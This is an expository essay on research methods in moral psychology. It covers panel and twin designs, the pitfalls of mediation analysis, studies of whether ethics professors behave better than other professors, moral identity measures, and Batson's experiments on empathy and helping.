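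To study the binding foundations, Kosic and colleagues asked people to imagine situations such as damaging a parked car when nobody was looking, and to estimate how likely they were to do the right thing. Binding values were associated with more moral choices only among people who thought that corruption, theft and similar wrongs were common in Italy. The outcome was only people's own prediction of what they would do, and in the first study the whole model explained 7 percent of its variance.

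Moral values may still influence behaviour despite these results. Hardly anyone thinks cruelty is fine, which may be why so few people torture animals. But a study of individual differences can easily miss a cause that nearly everyone shares, because a conviction that barely varies between people will not correlate with much.

### Cross-lagged panels

The relation between moral foundations and politics is stronger, so the more pressing problem is its direction. A single survey can't settle this, because a correlation between two variables is the same in both directions. Researchers therefore often survey the same people more than once and fit a cross-lagged panel model. With moral foundations M and political conservatism P at times 1 and 2, it has two equations:

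M₂ = aM₁ + bP₁ + e

P₂ = cP₁ + dM₁ + f

The coefficients a and c show how well each variable predicts its own later value, and e and f are the variation the model leaves unexplained. The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. If b is above zero, then among people with the same moral score at time 1, the more conservative ones tend to have higher moral scores at time 2. Researchers who find that b is larger than d usually conclude that politics influences morality more than morality influences politics.

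However, b and d can both be above zero when neither variable affects the other. Suppose everyone has a fixed level of M and a fixed level of P, and each survey catches them a little above or below these levels for reasons that don't last. The fixed levels are correlated, perhaps because of upbringing, so that M and P correlate at .40 whether researchers measure them in the same year or in different years. Moral scores correlate at .60 from one survey to the next, and political scores, which fluctuate less, at .80. If all variables have a variance of 1, the coefficients are:

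b = (.40 − .60 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .19

d = (.40 − .80 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .10

Politics now seems to influence later morality about twice as strongly as morality influences later politics. This happens because a single moral score is an imperfect guide to a person's fixed moral level, and her politics adds some information about that level. Her political score is a better guide to her fixed political level, so her moral score adds less information about it. The measure that fluctuates more will therefore tend to look like the effect.

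A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model avoids this by estimating a fixed level for each person on each variable. The lagged equations then apply only to deviations from that level, so the model tests whether someone who is more conservative than usual this year gives higher moral ratings than usual next year. In the example, both cross-lagged coefficients would be zero. The model needs at least three surveys, and it does not remove the influence of events that change both variables, such as joining a church. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021) applied such models to Dutch panel data about personality and political preferences.

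### Whether politics comes first

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith's *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019) tested whether moral foundations shape political ideology or ideology shapes moral foundations. Two of the three had co-written a 2017 paper which found that MFQ scores were less stable over time than political attitudes and showed little sign of genetic influence. We would not expect these results if the scores reflected inborn intuitions from which political attitudes develop, as moral foundations theory proposes.

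For the new paper, Hatemi and colleagues used three datasets in which people answered questions about morality and politics at several points in time. The datasets covered more than 1,000 participants in a panel of the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, moral foundations did not predict later ideology, and ideology was two or three times better at predicting moral foundations. In their own summary, Hatemi and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence" that political attitudes are the better predictor. Hatemi added that "Something predicting another measure doesn't prove causation".

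As the example of fixed levels shows, low stability in the moral scores can produce a stronger lagged effect of ideology even if people don't adjust their moral views to justify their politics. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* takes the low stability and the stronger lagged effect as two separate findings which suggest that people do make this adjustment, and counts both against moral foundations theory, but they may well be a single finding.

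Defenders of the theory objected that the 2017 paper's measurements were too poor. Hatemi and colleagues reply that problems with the questionnaire do not explain the earlier results. This reply only partly answers the worry about stability, because even a perfect questionnaire would give different scores in different years if people's moral views really fluctuated around a fixed level. The lagged effect supports the conclusion that politics comes first only if it remains once the model separates fixed differences among people from changes within them.

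Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later analysed two samples of twins with models that separate what the questionnaire items share from what is specific to each one, and found considerable genetic influence on the individualising and binding factors. If they are right, measurement error partly explains why the 2017 study did not find this influence. But political attitudes are heritable too, so a genetic influence on moral scores does not establish whether moral foundations shape political attitudes or the reverse.

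A defender of the theory can also say that the MFQ measures what people endorse on reflection, while the theory is about fast intuitions. Politics might then affect people's answers without changing their intuitions. Hatemi and colleagues allow for this when they limit their conclusion to moral evaluations "as measured by MFQs". But this defence also weakens the claim that liberals and conservatives have different moral foundations, because much of the evidence for that claim comes from the same questionnaire.

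Experiments on moral framing do not settle whether moral foundations cause political views. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, conservatives who read an argument against Donald Trump supported him less when it appealed to loyalty than when it appealed to fairness. The researchers changed the argument, not the readers' moral foundations, so the result shows that conservatives find some moral arguments more persuasive than others. The experiment would have turned out the same way if being conservative had led them to care about loyalty.

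### What twins can show about direction

Twin data can also test the direction of causation, without waiting for people to change. Suppose that dutifulness and conservatism correlate at .40 within a person. Suppose also that dutifulness correlates at .60 between identical twins and .35 between fraternal twins, and that conservatism correlates at .50 between identical twins and .40 between fraternal twins. We can then ask how strongly one twin's dutifulness should correlate with the other twin's conservatism under each direction of causation.

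If dutifulness makes people conservative, and nothing else links the two, one twin's dutifulness correlates with the other's conservatism only because twins resemble each other in dutifulness. This correlation should be .40 × .60, or .24, for identical twins and .40 × .35, or .14, for fraternal twins. If conservatism makes people dutiful, the correlation depends on the twins' similarity in conservatism and should be .20 for identical twins and .16 for fraternal twins. If the correlation comes entirely from genes that affect both traits, it should be about twice as high for identical twins as for fraternal twins.

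The test needs large samples because the two causal accounts make similar predictions. It cannot tell them apart if both traits run in families in the same way, because the predictions are then identical. Like panel studies, it can also give the wrong direction if researchers measure one trait much less accurately than the other.

Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi applied this reasoning to personality and politics in *Correlation not Causation* (2012), using data on American and Australian twins. They concluded that personality traits and political attitudes do not cause each other, and that the two are related mainly because some of the same genes influence both. Hatemi and Verhulst followed this up in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (2015), using two samples of twins surveyed repeatedly.

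The 2012 paper contained a serious error. It used Hans Eysenck's psychoticism scale, which despite its name measures traits such as tough-mindedness and impulsivity. The paper reported that people with high scores were more conservative, when they were more liberal. It also reported that higher scores on neuroticism and on social desirability (a tendency to claim good qualities one doesn't have) went with liberalism, when they went with conservatism. After Steven Ludeke and Stig Rasmussen pointed out the likely mistake, Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi published an *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* in 2016. Retraction Watch, a website about corrections and retractions in science, quotes their explanation that a codebook made for the project had the political items the wrong way round.

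Hatemi told Retraction Watch that the mistake did not affect the conclusions, because he and his co-authors cared only about the size of the correlations and where they came from. He is right that the mistake did not change either of these, and Ludeke agrees. Reversing the political scale changes the sign of its correlations with personality, both within one person and between twins, but not their size. It also does not change how strongly twins resemble each other in their politics, so the comparison between identical and fraternal pairs gives the same result.

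The episode still reflects badly on causal explanations in this field. Verhulst and his co-authors had explained why they expected tough-minded people to be more conservative. The miscoded data seemed to confirm this, and other researchers cited the paper dozens of times. Theories about personality and politics seem flexible enough to provide a plausible explanation for a result with the wrong sign. The statistician Andrew Gelman's complaint was more basic. He told Retraction Watch that the causal analysis made no sense to him, and he objected to the arbitrary rule of examining only correlations above .2 in both sexes.

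### Mediation analysis

Researchers who know which variable comes first usually also want to know how it has its effect. The standard method is mediation analysis, which divides the effect of X on Y into an indirect part that passes through a third variable, M, and a direct part that does not. In this analysis, leaders seemed to increase effort by motivating people, but similar wording alone could have produced that result. Mediation analysis can also find a mechanism that doesn't exist, even in a randomised experiment with perfect measurements.

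Suppose a coin toss decides who takes an ethics course, so X is 1 for those who take it and 0 for the rest. M is moral concern after the course, and Y is how much people help others in the following month. The truth, which the researchers don't know, is

M = .5X + U + e

Y = U + e′

where U is something that increases both concern and helping, such as a religious upbringing. U, e and e′ are independent of X and of one another, and each has a variance of 1. The course raises moral concern by half a unit, but neither the course nor moral concern has any effect on helping.

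The usual analysis has three steps:

1. Regress M on X. The coefficient is .5, which is correct because X is random.
2. Regress Y on M and X together. Apart from the effect of X, M consists of U + e, which has a variance of 2. Its covariance with Y is 1, the variance of U. The coefficient for M is therefore 1/2, or .5, though the true effect is zero.
3. Multiply the two coefficients. The indirect effect is .5 × .5 = .25.

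With 400 people, half of them on the course, the 95 percent confidence interval for the indirect effect would run from about .11 to .39. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate. The researchers would also find a direct effect of −.25, because the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect, which is zero. They might report that the course makes people more helpful by increasing their moral concern, and that something else about it makes them less helpful.

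The second step is mistaken because the coin toss only made people on the course comparable to those not on it. People with high moral concern were not made comparable to those with low moral concern. If the researchers had measured U and included it in the second regression, the coefficient for M would have been zero.

Causes are harder to establish from surveys because nobody has randomised anything. Van den Berg and colleagues found that the coefficient for general moral values fell once they included concern for animals. This could happen because general values make people care about animals and therefore eat less meat, as a mediation analyst might conclude, but it could also happen because vegetarian friends persuaded people both to care about animals and to eat less meat. Similarly, a researcher can often use data from one survey to support both the claim that moral foundations affect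 donations through ideology and the claim that ideology affects donations through moral foundations.

To claim mediation from an experiment like the one with the ethics course, researchers need good reason to believe three further things:

- No unmeasured variable affects both M and Y. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong such a variable would have to be to explain the result. In the example, it would have to make the unexplained parts of M and Y correlate at .50, which is exactly what U does.
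- The course does not change anything else that affects both M and Y. If people made friends on the course who talked to them about morality and also took them along to volunteer, moral concern might get the credit for what the friends did.
- M comes before Y, and the questionnaire measures it with little error. Otherwise helping may have increased concern, or the analysis may attribute part of the indirect effect to the direct one.

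The best evidence would come from a second experiment that changes moral concern itself and observes whether people help more. The intervention must not affect helping by another route, and such interventions are hard to find. Even two perfect experiments might mislead if people differ in how they respond. Suppose the course raises concern by one unit in half of the participants, but their concern has no effect on how much they help. The other half would help one unit more if their concern rose by one unit, but the course leaves their concern unchanged. The average effect of the course on concern is .5, as is the average effect of concern on helping, so their product is .25 again. Yet the course has not made anyone more helpful by increasing their moral concern.

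## Ethics professors, moral self-image and observed conduct

If moral views guide conduct, we might expect people who think about morality for a living to behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), both philosophers, tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* by comparing 198 professors of ethics with 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy. For some kinds of conduct, they could compare what the professors thought was right, what they said they did, and what they actually did.

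### What the professors thought, said and did

The professors worked at universities in five American states, and 58 percent of those who received the survey in early 2009 returned it. They first rated various acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour. The online version had no back button, so online respondents could not soften their ratings after seeing the questions about their behaviour.

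Schwitzgebel and Rust also had state voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. Over almost a year, they sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, with questions about matters such as office hours. An earlier draft of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives the following figures.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
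|---|---|---|---|
| Think regular voting is good (%) | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Think not consistently answering student emails is bad (%) | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| Replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad (%) | 60 | 45 | 19 |
| Say they ate it at their last evening meal (%) | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Think not registering as an organ donor is bad (%) | 60 | 56 | 42 |
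| Say they are registered donors (%) | 68 | 65 | 69 |
| Think giving 10 percent of income to charity is good (%) | 89 | 85 | 73 |
| Percentage of income they say they gave in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Ethicists had stricter views on meat, organ donation and charity, but they did not clearly behave better. To check whether small differences added up, Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct. The averages were 4.4 for ethicists, 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for professors outside philosophy.

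The professors described themselves more accurately on some topics than on others. Nearly everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and the 88 people with complete records slightly underreported how often they had voted since 2000. But about two fifths of the philosophers who were not on the association's membership list said they were members. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three, only 31 percent answered all three. Some later explained that they had been thinking of students whose names they recognised. Across the whole sample, claimed reply rates correlated at only .14 with actual replies. Professors who thought it was bad to neglect such emails answered 63 percent of them, and the others answered 61 percent.

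The survey also asked how bad it is to answer a survey dishonestly. Philosophers who gave two or more suspicious answers, such as claiming to answer every email when they had ignored one, condemned such dishonesty more strongly than the other philosophers did.

### Whether ethical reflection improves conduct

The results count against the view that ethical reflection generally makes people behave better, but some comparisons are much more informative than others. The voting records are accurate, cover several years, and show almost no difference between the groups. Voting rates also varied equally within each group, so ethics is unlikely to make some professors much better citizens and others much worse. The emails are good evidence too, because the professors did not know anyone was testing them.

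However, ethicists' opinions about voting and emails were no stricter than other professors' opinions. If reflection improves conduct by changing people's minds, these issues are poor tests of whether it does so. Eating meat, organ donation and charity are better tests, but for these the study has to rely mostly on the professors' own reports of what they do.

The meat comparison is too weak to show that ethicists ignore their own conclusions. Ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to report eating meat at their last evening meal, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 18 points less likely to 2 points more likely. And 27 percent of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 13 percent of professors outside philosophy. In the one direct test of charity, half of the professors were offered a $10 donation to a charity of their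 choice if they returned the survey. Ethicists' response rate was 59 percent with or without the offer, while the rate among other philosophers was 67 percent with it and 59 percent without it. However, a $10 donation is probably too small to reveal much about anyone's generosity.

All of these comparisons also assume that ethicists reflect more on their own lives than other professors do and are otherwise similar to them. But ethicists chose their field, so they may have differed from other professors beforehand. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that people with weak moral feelings might be drawn to ethics and then use reasoning to bring their conduct up to average, in which case reflection would have improved it. Ethicists may also think no more about their own conduct than chemists do. Or reflection could improve some people's conduct and give others better excuses, so that the effects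 cancel out.

The voting data also fit the explanation that ethicists may have adjusted their opinions to their habits, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call rationalisation. The groups voted equally often, but the view that voting is good correlated with actual voting at .36 among ethicists, .14 among other philosophers and .01 among professors outside philosophy. However, ethicists' opinions and conduct did not match more closely in general. The match was closest among professors outside philosophy for charity, and among philosophers who were not ethicists for keeping in touch with one's mother. With so many comparisons, the voting result could easily be due to chance.

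Schwitzgebel and Rust noted in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2016) that one or both of them had led every quantitative study of the question published so far. In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, on which they held stricter views and reported better behaviour.

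Random assignment avoids the problem that people choose whether to study ethics. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported that they had randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. Campus receipts showed that the share of meals with meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. The experiment does not show whether the arguments, an optional video or the discussion with classmates made the difference. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat the findings about professors as an initial challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over conduct. That seems fair for conduct in general, but a week of instruction can apparently change which meals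 students buy.

### Seeing oneself as a moral person

Perhaps moral behaviour depends on how much someone cares about being a moral person, rather than on what she thinks about particular acts. The usual measure of this is the moral identity scale that Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published in 2002. Respondents read nine adjectives, including "caring", "fair", "hardworking" and "honest", and imagine a person with these characteristics. Then they rate ten statements about themselves. Some measure internalisation, which is how much they want to be such a person, as in "I strongly desire to have these characteristics". The others measure symbolisation, which is how much they show these characteristics in public, for instance through their hobbies, clothes and memberships.

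Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies of moral identity, about two thirds of which used this scale. The average correlation with moral behaviour was .22, or about 5 percent of the variance, and was similar for helping others, avoiding harm and following professional ethics. Where studies reported the two dimensions separately, Hertz and Krettenauer used only internalisation, which usually predicts better, so the average is weak evidence of how well symbolisation predicts behaviour.

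The correlation between moral identity and conduct was .25 when people reported both themselves, and .21 when the conduct was observed or someone else reported it. Self-flattery therefore seems to inflate the result only a little. The correlation was .17 for directly observed behaviour alone, but Hertz and Krettenauer point out that observers usually see one narrow situation, while a report on past conduct covers many.

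The correlation was lowest, at .11, in ten studies that used reaction times to measure moral identity or tried to activate it by reminding people of it. Six of the ten used reminders, which are closer to an intervention than a questionnaire is. But a brief reminder is a much smaller change than the difference between someone who has always cared about honesty and someone who never has. Both the low correlation and the higher ones are therefore weak evidence about whether moral identity affects conduct. Moral identity also predicts conduct no better than moral judgement or moral emotions do.

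### Self-image and reputation

Moral identity scores are based only on what people report about themselves. Pringle and colleagues (2024) combined self-reports with ratings by people who knew the participants, and distinguished the view of a person's moral character that she and her acquaintances share, the part of her self-image that they do not share, and the part of her reputation that she does not share.

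In a simplified example, each person rates her own morality, two friends rate it too, and all ratings have a variance of 1. Her rating and a friend's can correlate only through the shared view, so if they correlate at .30, the shared view accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each. The two friends' ratings have both the shared view and her reputation in common, so if they correlate at .45, reputation accounts for another 15 percent of the variance in the friends' ratings. The remaining 70 percent of the variance in her own rating comes from private self-image and measurement error, which a researcher could separate by asking her again later.

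Separating the view of a person's character that they share with their friends from their private self-image improves on a single self-report, because a researcher can check which part predicts conduct. If only private self-image predicted the good deeds people claimed, we would suspect that they were flattering themselves. But agreement does not prove that the shared view is correct. A woman's friends may think she is honest largely because of what she has told them, so a good liar could score very high on shared character.

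### Why questionnaires and behavioural tasks disagree

When self-reports correlate weakly with a behavioural task, the task's low reliability is often at least part of the reason, so the weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know themselves or are lying. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, a task has a reliability of .30, and the attributes they measure correlate at .50, the scores will correlate at only .50 × √(.80 × .30), or about .24.

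Three emails hardly distinguish careful correspondents from careless ones among the 122 professors who said they answered everything. In this group, 31 percent answered all three emails, 39 percent two, 25 percent one and 4 percent none. If each professor had a 66 percent chance of answering any given email, we would expect about 29, 44, 23 and 4 percent. The emails are still useful for comparing ethicists with other professors, because chance differences mostly average out in large groups.

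Many laboratory tasks have the same strengths and weaknesses, a combination psychologists call the reliability paradox. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains it with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when "blue" does. Researchers can easily demonstrate this delay in small samples, but a person's delay on one occasion often doesn't predict their delay on the next very well.

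Reliability is the share of variance that is not error, so it depends on how much people really differ. Suppose the average delay is 50 milliseconds, true differences among people have a variance of 100, and error has a variance of 400. The reliability is 100/500, or .20. The standard deviation of the scores is √500, about 22 milliseconds, so the average delay is more than two standard deviations above zero and easy to detect. If true differences instead have a variance of 1,600 and the error stays the same, the reliability rises to .80. But the standard deviation also rises, to about 45 milliseconds, which makes the same average delay harder to detect.

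Experimenters like tasks that affect nearly everyone in much the same way, but these tasks are often bad at ranking people. A procedure like Milgram's might therefore show convincingly that a situation changes conduct, yet be nearly useless for testing whether a questionnaire identifies the kinder participants.

Two further explanations would apply even to a very precise task. First, a questionnaire covers what someone is generally like, whereas a task records one occasion, and one act is a poor guide to an average over many. Second, tasks may measure what people can do when they try (maximal performance), while questionnaires cover what they typically do. For example, a boy who can sit still for nine minutes while a researcher watches may fidget through every lesson.

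*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaires with a behavioural task as measures of self-control, perseverance and conscientiousness. The study took place in French middle schools in poor areas and collected 3,997 sets of measurements. Pupils filled in a questionnaire about themselves and did a task in which they could either solve easy subtractions or watch entertaining videos, in three blocks of three minutes. One teacher per class also rated the pupils. The team polled 114 researchers beforehand, and 65 percent expected the task to be the best measure.

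Teachers' ratings correlated at .40 to .47 with an index of good discipline based on absences, lateness and punishments, while the pupils' own ratings correlated at .13 to .27 and the task at .15. Low reliability does not fully explain the task's weak correlation, because its scores were about as stable from one year to the next as the questionnaire scores. The task seems to have measured something fairly lasting about the pupils that was not closely related to how they behaved at school.

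The study is good evidence that behaviour in a task is not always more informative than answers on a questionnaire. But it mostly supports questionnaires filled in by teachers, since the pupils' self-reports had only a slight and uneven advantage over the task. Teachers also know about absences and punishments, so Boon-Falleur and colleagues adjusted for the current year's results and found that the ratings predicted discipline and grades a year later. As in the panel studies of morality and politics, the ratings could predict these outcomes even if self-control had no effect on them.

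Self-reports can mislead researchers who are testing an intervention. Boon-Falleur and colleagues mention a school anti-bullying programme after which pupils reported more violence, although teachers' reports and objective measures showed less. The pupils had apparently become better at recognising bullying. An honesty course could similarly lower participants' self-reported honesty by making them notice lies they used to overlook.

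### Measuring how good a person is overall

All of these measures cover only part of morality. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask what it would take to measure the whole. They set out four conceptual requirements:

1. There must be general facts about how morally good a person is. If right and wrong depended entirely on the culture or on the details of each situation, no general score could capture them.
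2. The measure must correctly identify what is good and what is bad.
3. It must give the right weight to different parts of morality, such as kindness and fairness.
4. It must apply clearly and consistently to different people, groups and times.

The seven-point total for professors shows how hard the second and third requirements are to meet. Professors got one point for belonging to an academic society and another for not eating meat at one dinner, and each counted as much as being an organ donor. Schwitzgebel and Rust chose the seven kinds of conduct because most philosophers in the survey approved of them, and did not regard the total as a valid measure of anyone's character. If a researcher instead asked "How moral are you?" and let respondents decide what that means, a committed Nazi could honestly give himself a high score, and two people with the same score might mean completely different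 things by it.

Even if we agree about what is good, there may be no exact way to combine a person's qualities into an overall moral score. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether someone stingy but fair is better than someone generous who plays favourites. They think precise scores are impossible but rough comparisons are often possible, such as that Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King.

The studies of ethics professors leave open whether a single disposition causes a person's good and bad acts. If overall goodness is only a summary of those acts, as socioeconomic status is a summary of income, education and occupation, a measure of it could be accurate without explaining why people acted as they did.

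People who rate themselves know more about their own actions and motives than anyone else does, but they have reasons to flatter themselves. In one study, job applicants scored half a standard deviation higher on sincerity, and 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness, than people who answered the same questionnaire for low-stakes research. The scores would still rank people correctly if everyone exaggerated equally, but better people may judge themselves more harshly. Prisoners in another study rated themselves above the average member of the community on every good trait they were asked about except obeying the law.

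Friends and colleagues see only part of a person's life, and they often describe her even more favourably than she describes herself. The ideal informant would know her well but not like her much, and such people are hard to recruit.

Observing conduct avoids the problem of people flattering themselves in surveys, but researchers can still misinterpret what they observe. In a study of online workers who could keep a bonus or donate it, 47 percent gave financial need as their main reason for keeping it, so counting them as selfish would be a mistake. The most revealing acts, such as saving a life or cheating on a spouse, are either too rare or too private to observe. Recordings of everyday conversation can capture sympathy, but listeners usually can't tell a lie from any other remark. Biological measures such as genes or brain scans are too indirect or too noisy to support conclusions about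 an individual's morality.

Sun and Schwitzgebel are more hopeful about measures of narrower traits such as compassion or honesty, which leave less room for disagreement than goodness as a whole, though serious problems remain. They suggest that if someone shows many different kinds of compassionate behaviour, the simplest explanation may be an underlying compassionate disposition. This hypothesis is reasonable, but as with honesty, consistent behaviour alone would not establish it.

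Researchers who study how people see themselves can also use self-reports without assuming that they are accurate. If one group rates itself as more moral than another, it may flatter itself more, and in such a study that would be a finding rather than a measurement error. Some questions require no measure of character. Researchers can use students' food receipts to test whether an ethics class makes them eat less meat, without having to show that they have become more compassionate.

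## Experiments on empathy and helping

People who score high on empathy questionnaires tend to help others more than people who score low, but the scores don't show why. Suppose a woman says on a questionnaire that other people's misfortunes upset her, and later helps an injured neighbour. She may want him to be better off, want to end her own distress at seeing his pain, or worry about what people will say if she walks past. Any of these motives could produce both her answers and her help, so we couldn't tell which one she had even from a strong correlation between empathy scores and helping. Asking her might not settle it either, since she has reason to name the first motive and may not know her real one.

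An experimenter can instead put people in situations where different motives would lead to different actions. The social psychologist Daniel Batson has done this for about four decades. He uses "empathy" for feelings directed at a person in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, and "personal distress" for self-oriented feelings such as alarm and anxiety. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy makes people want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake. The opposing view, egoism, is that people ultimately want only their own benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains, an egoist can accept that empathy makes people help but deny that they help for the other person's sake.

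### Taking Elaine's place

In an experiment that Batson and his co-workers published in 1981, 44 female students each watched, on what they believed was closed-circuit television, another student named Elaine trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working for the experimenters, and the broadcast was a recording. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the participant might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she was willing.

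The experimenters varied empathy by giving each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the participant's own or very different. They varied ease of escape by telling some participants that they could leave if they refused to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused.

Someone who only wants to end her own distress should leave if she can, but if she has to keep watching, she may prefer to take the shocks herself. Leaving would not satisfy someone who cares about Elaine, because Elaine would still be getting shocks. Both accounts allow that people with little empathy also feel distress, so both predict that these people will help more when escape is difficult.

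If participants instead help in order to look good, ease of escape should make no difference, because the experimenter hears a refusal whether or not they are allowed to leave. They should help more when empathy is high if they expect more blame for abandoning someone who arouses sympathy. The table gives the level of helping predicted for each motive and the number of participants who agreed to take the shocks.

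| Empathy and escape | Ending one's own distress | Concern for Elaine | Looking good | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Low | Low | Low | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | High | High | Low | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathy, easy escape | Low | High | High | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| High empathy, difficult escape | High | High | High | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The first two motives predict different behaviour only when empathy is high and escape is easy, and nearly everyone in that group helped. Eleven people are too few to measure a rate of helping accurately, but the difference between 2 and 10 helpers is large. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about twice in a thousand experiments if similarity to Elaine had no effect.

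But the experiment cannot rule out a wish to look good as a motive for helping. The results would be the same if participants with little empathy helped in order to end their own distress and those with a lot of empathy helped in order to avoid blame.

### Tests of other motives

Archer and Gollwitzer (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy*, examined how empathy combines with the prospect of being judged by others. In 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested whether fear of disapproval explains why empathy increases helping, by varying whether anyone would find out about a refusal. Participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. Some had to imagine how Janet felt, which usually increases empathy, while others had to concentrate on her writing technique. In the secret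 version, only the participants would read the notes, they replied in a sealed envelope, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. In the public version, both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Participants who imagined Janet's feelings offered more time in both versions, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

The escape experiment also assumed that participants would stop feeling bad once they left. But a participant who felt for Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her afterwards. If so, helping Elaine would be the only way for the participant to end her own distress, and egoism would also predict that she would help. Eric Stocks and others therefore varied how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Participants who felt more empathy still helped more when they expected to forget the victim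 easily.

Another possible egoistic motive for helping is to share the victim's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this. In one, some participants would hear whether the young woman they helped had improved and others would not. In the other two, participants learned that a needy person's chance of improvement was 20, 50 or 80 percent, then chose whether to get news of that person. If people wanted to share the joy, those who felt more empathy should have been especially likely to choose news when the odds were good, but none of the experiments found the pattern that this motive predicts.

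In one experiment that broke the usual pattern, Batson and his co-workers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even participants who felt a lot of empathy mostly helped only when escape was difficult. Batson's hypothesis allows for this, because a wish to help can be weaker than a wish to avoid severe pain. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If researchers don't specify how strong the altruistic desire is, they can use it to explain both why people help when helping is moderately painful and why they refuse when it is very painful.

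*Evidence for Altruism*, by Batson and Shaw (1991), considered the results impressive support for the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious. It points out that the sealed envelopes in the Janet experiment do not rule out fear of divine punishment, because participants could still believe that God knew what they chose. People might also help to obey a norm that one should help, which would be neither egoism nor altruism, or out of habit. There is stronger evidence for the link between empathy and helping than for any particular motive. A preregistered 2018 study by William McAuliffe and others, with 680 online participants, clearly supported the link.

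### Empathy or a sense of oneness

In 1997, *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, by Robert Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, proposed an explanation that none of these experiments had tested. It argued that the conditions that produce empathy also make people see more of themselves in the other person. Imagining another person's feelings may blur the boundary between self and other. Similarity and familiarity may also act as signs of shared genes, which people have evolved to protect. If part of the helper's self is in the person she helps, her help may not be selfless.

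In one study, 90 students were asked to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathy, distress and sadness, and their "oneness" with the person. To measure oneness, students chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and rated how far they would use the word "we" to describe it.

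Empathy correlated at .45 with willingness to help, and oneness at .76. The regression coefficient for empathy was .90 at first, .62 after the researchers added distress and sadness, and .11 after they added oneness. Oneness accounted for 30 percent of the variance in helping beyond what the other measures explained, and empathy for less than half a percent. Two further studies, with 74 and 263 students, gave similar results for other kinds of need, including a minor one in which someone had to make a phone call.

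These studies are good evidence that closeness matters for helping but poor evidence that oneness does, because the researchers randomly assigned the relationship and only measured the feeling of oneness. The mediation analyses of moral concern have the same problem. Average oneness rose from 3.16 for an acquaintance to 4.57 for a relative, and helping rose from 4.13 to 6.89, while empathy barely changed, from 4.36 to 4.50. Anything else that increases with closeness, such as a duty to relatives or an expectation of getting help in return, could therefore make oneness look like the cause. The students also only said what they would do in an imaginary situation, whereas Batson's participants thought they would really get the shocks.

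Batson accepted that his hypothesis requires people to distinguish themselves from those they help, but doubted that they ever lose the distinction, "except perhaps in some mystical states". He and his co-workers ran two experiments meant to avoid the methodological problems they saw in Cialdini's studies. They measured merging with the circles, ratings of similarity, and the difference between how participants described themselves and the other person. Empathy again clearly affected helping. Cialdini's group replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* (1997) that new data and reanalyses still pointed to oneness as the source of costly help, and that empathy alone produced superficial help at best.

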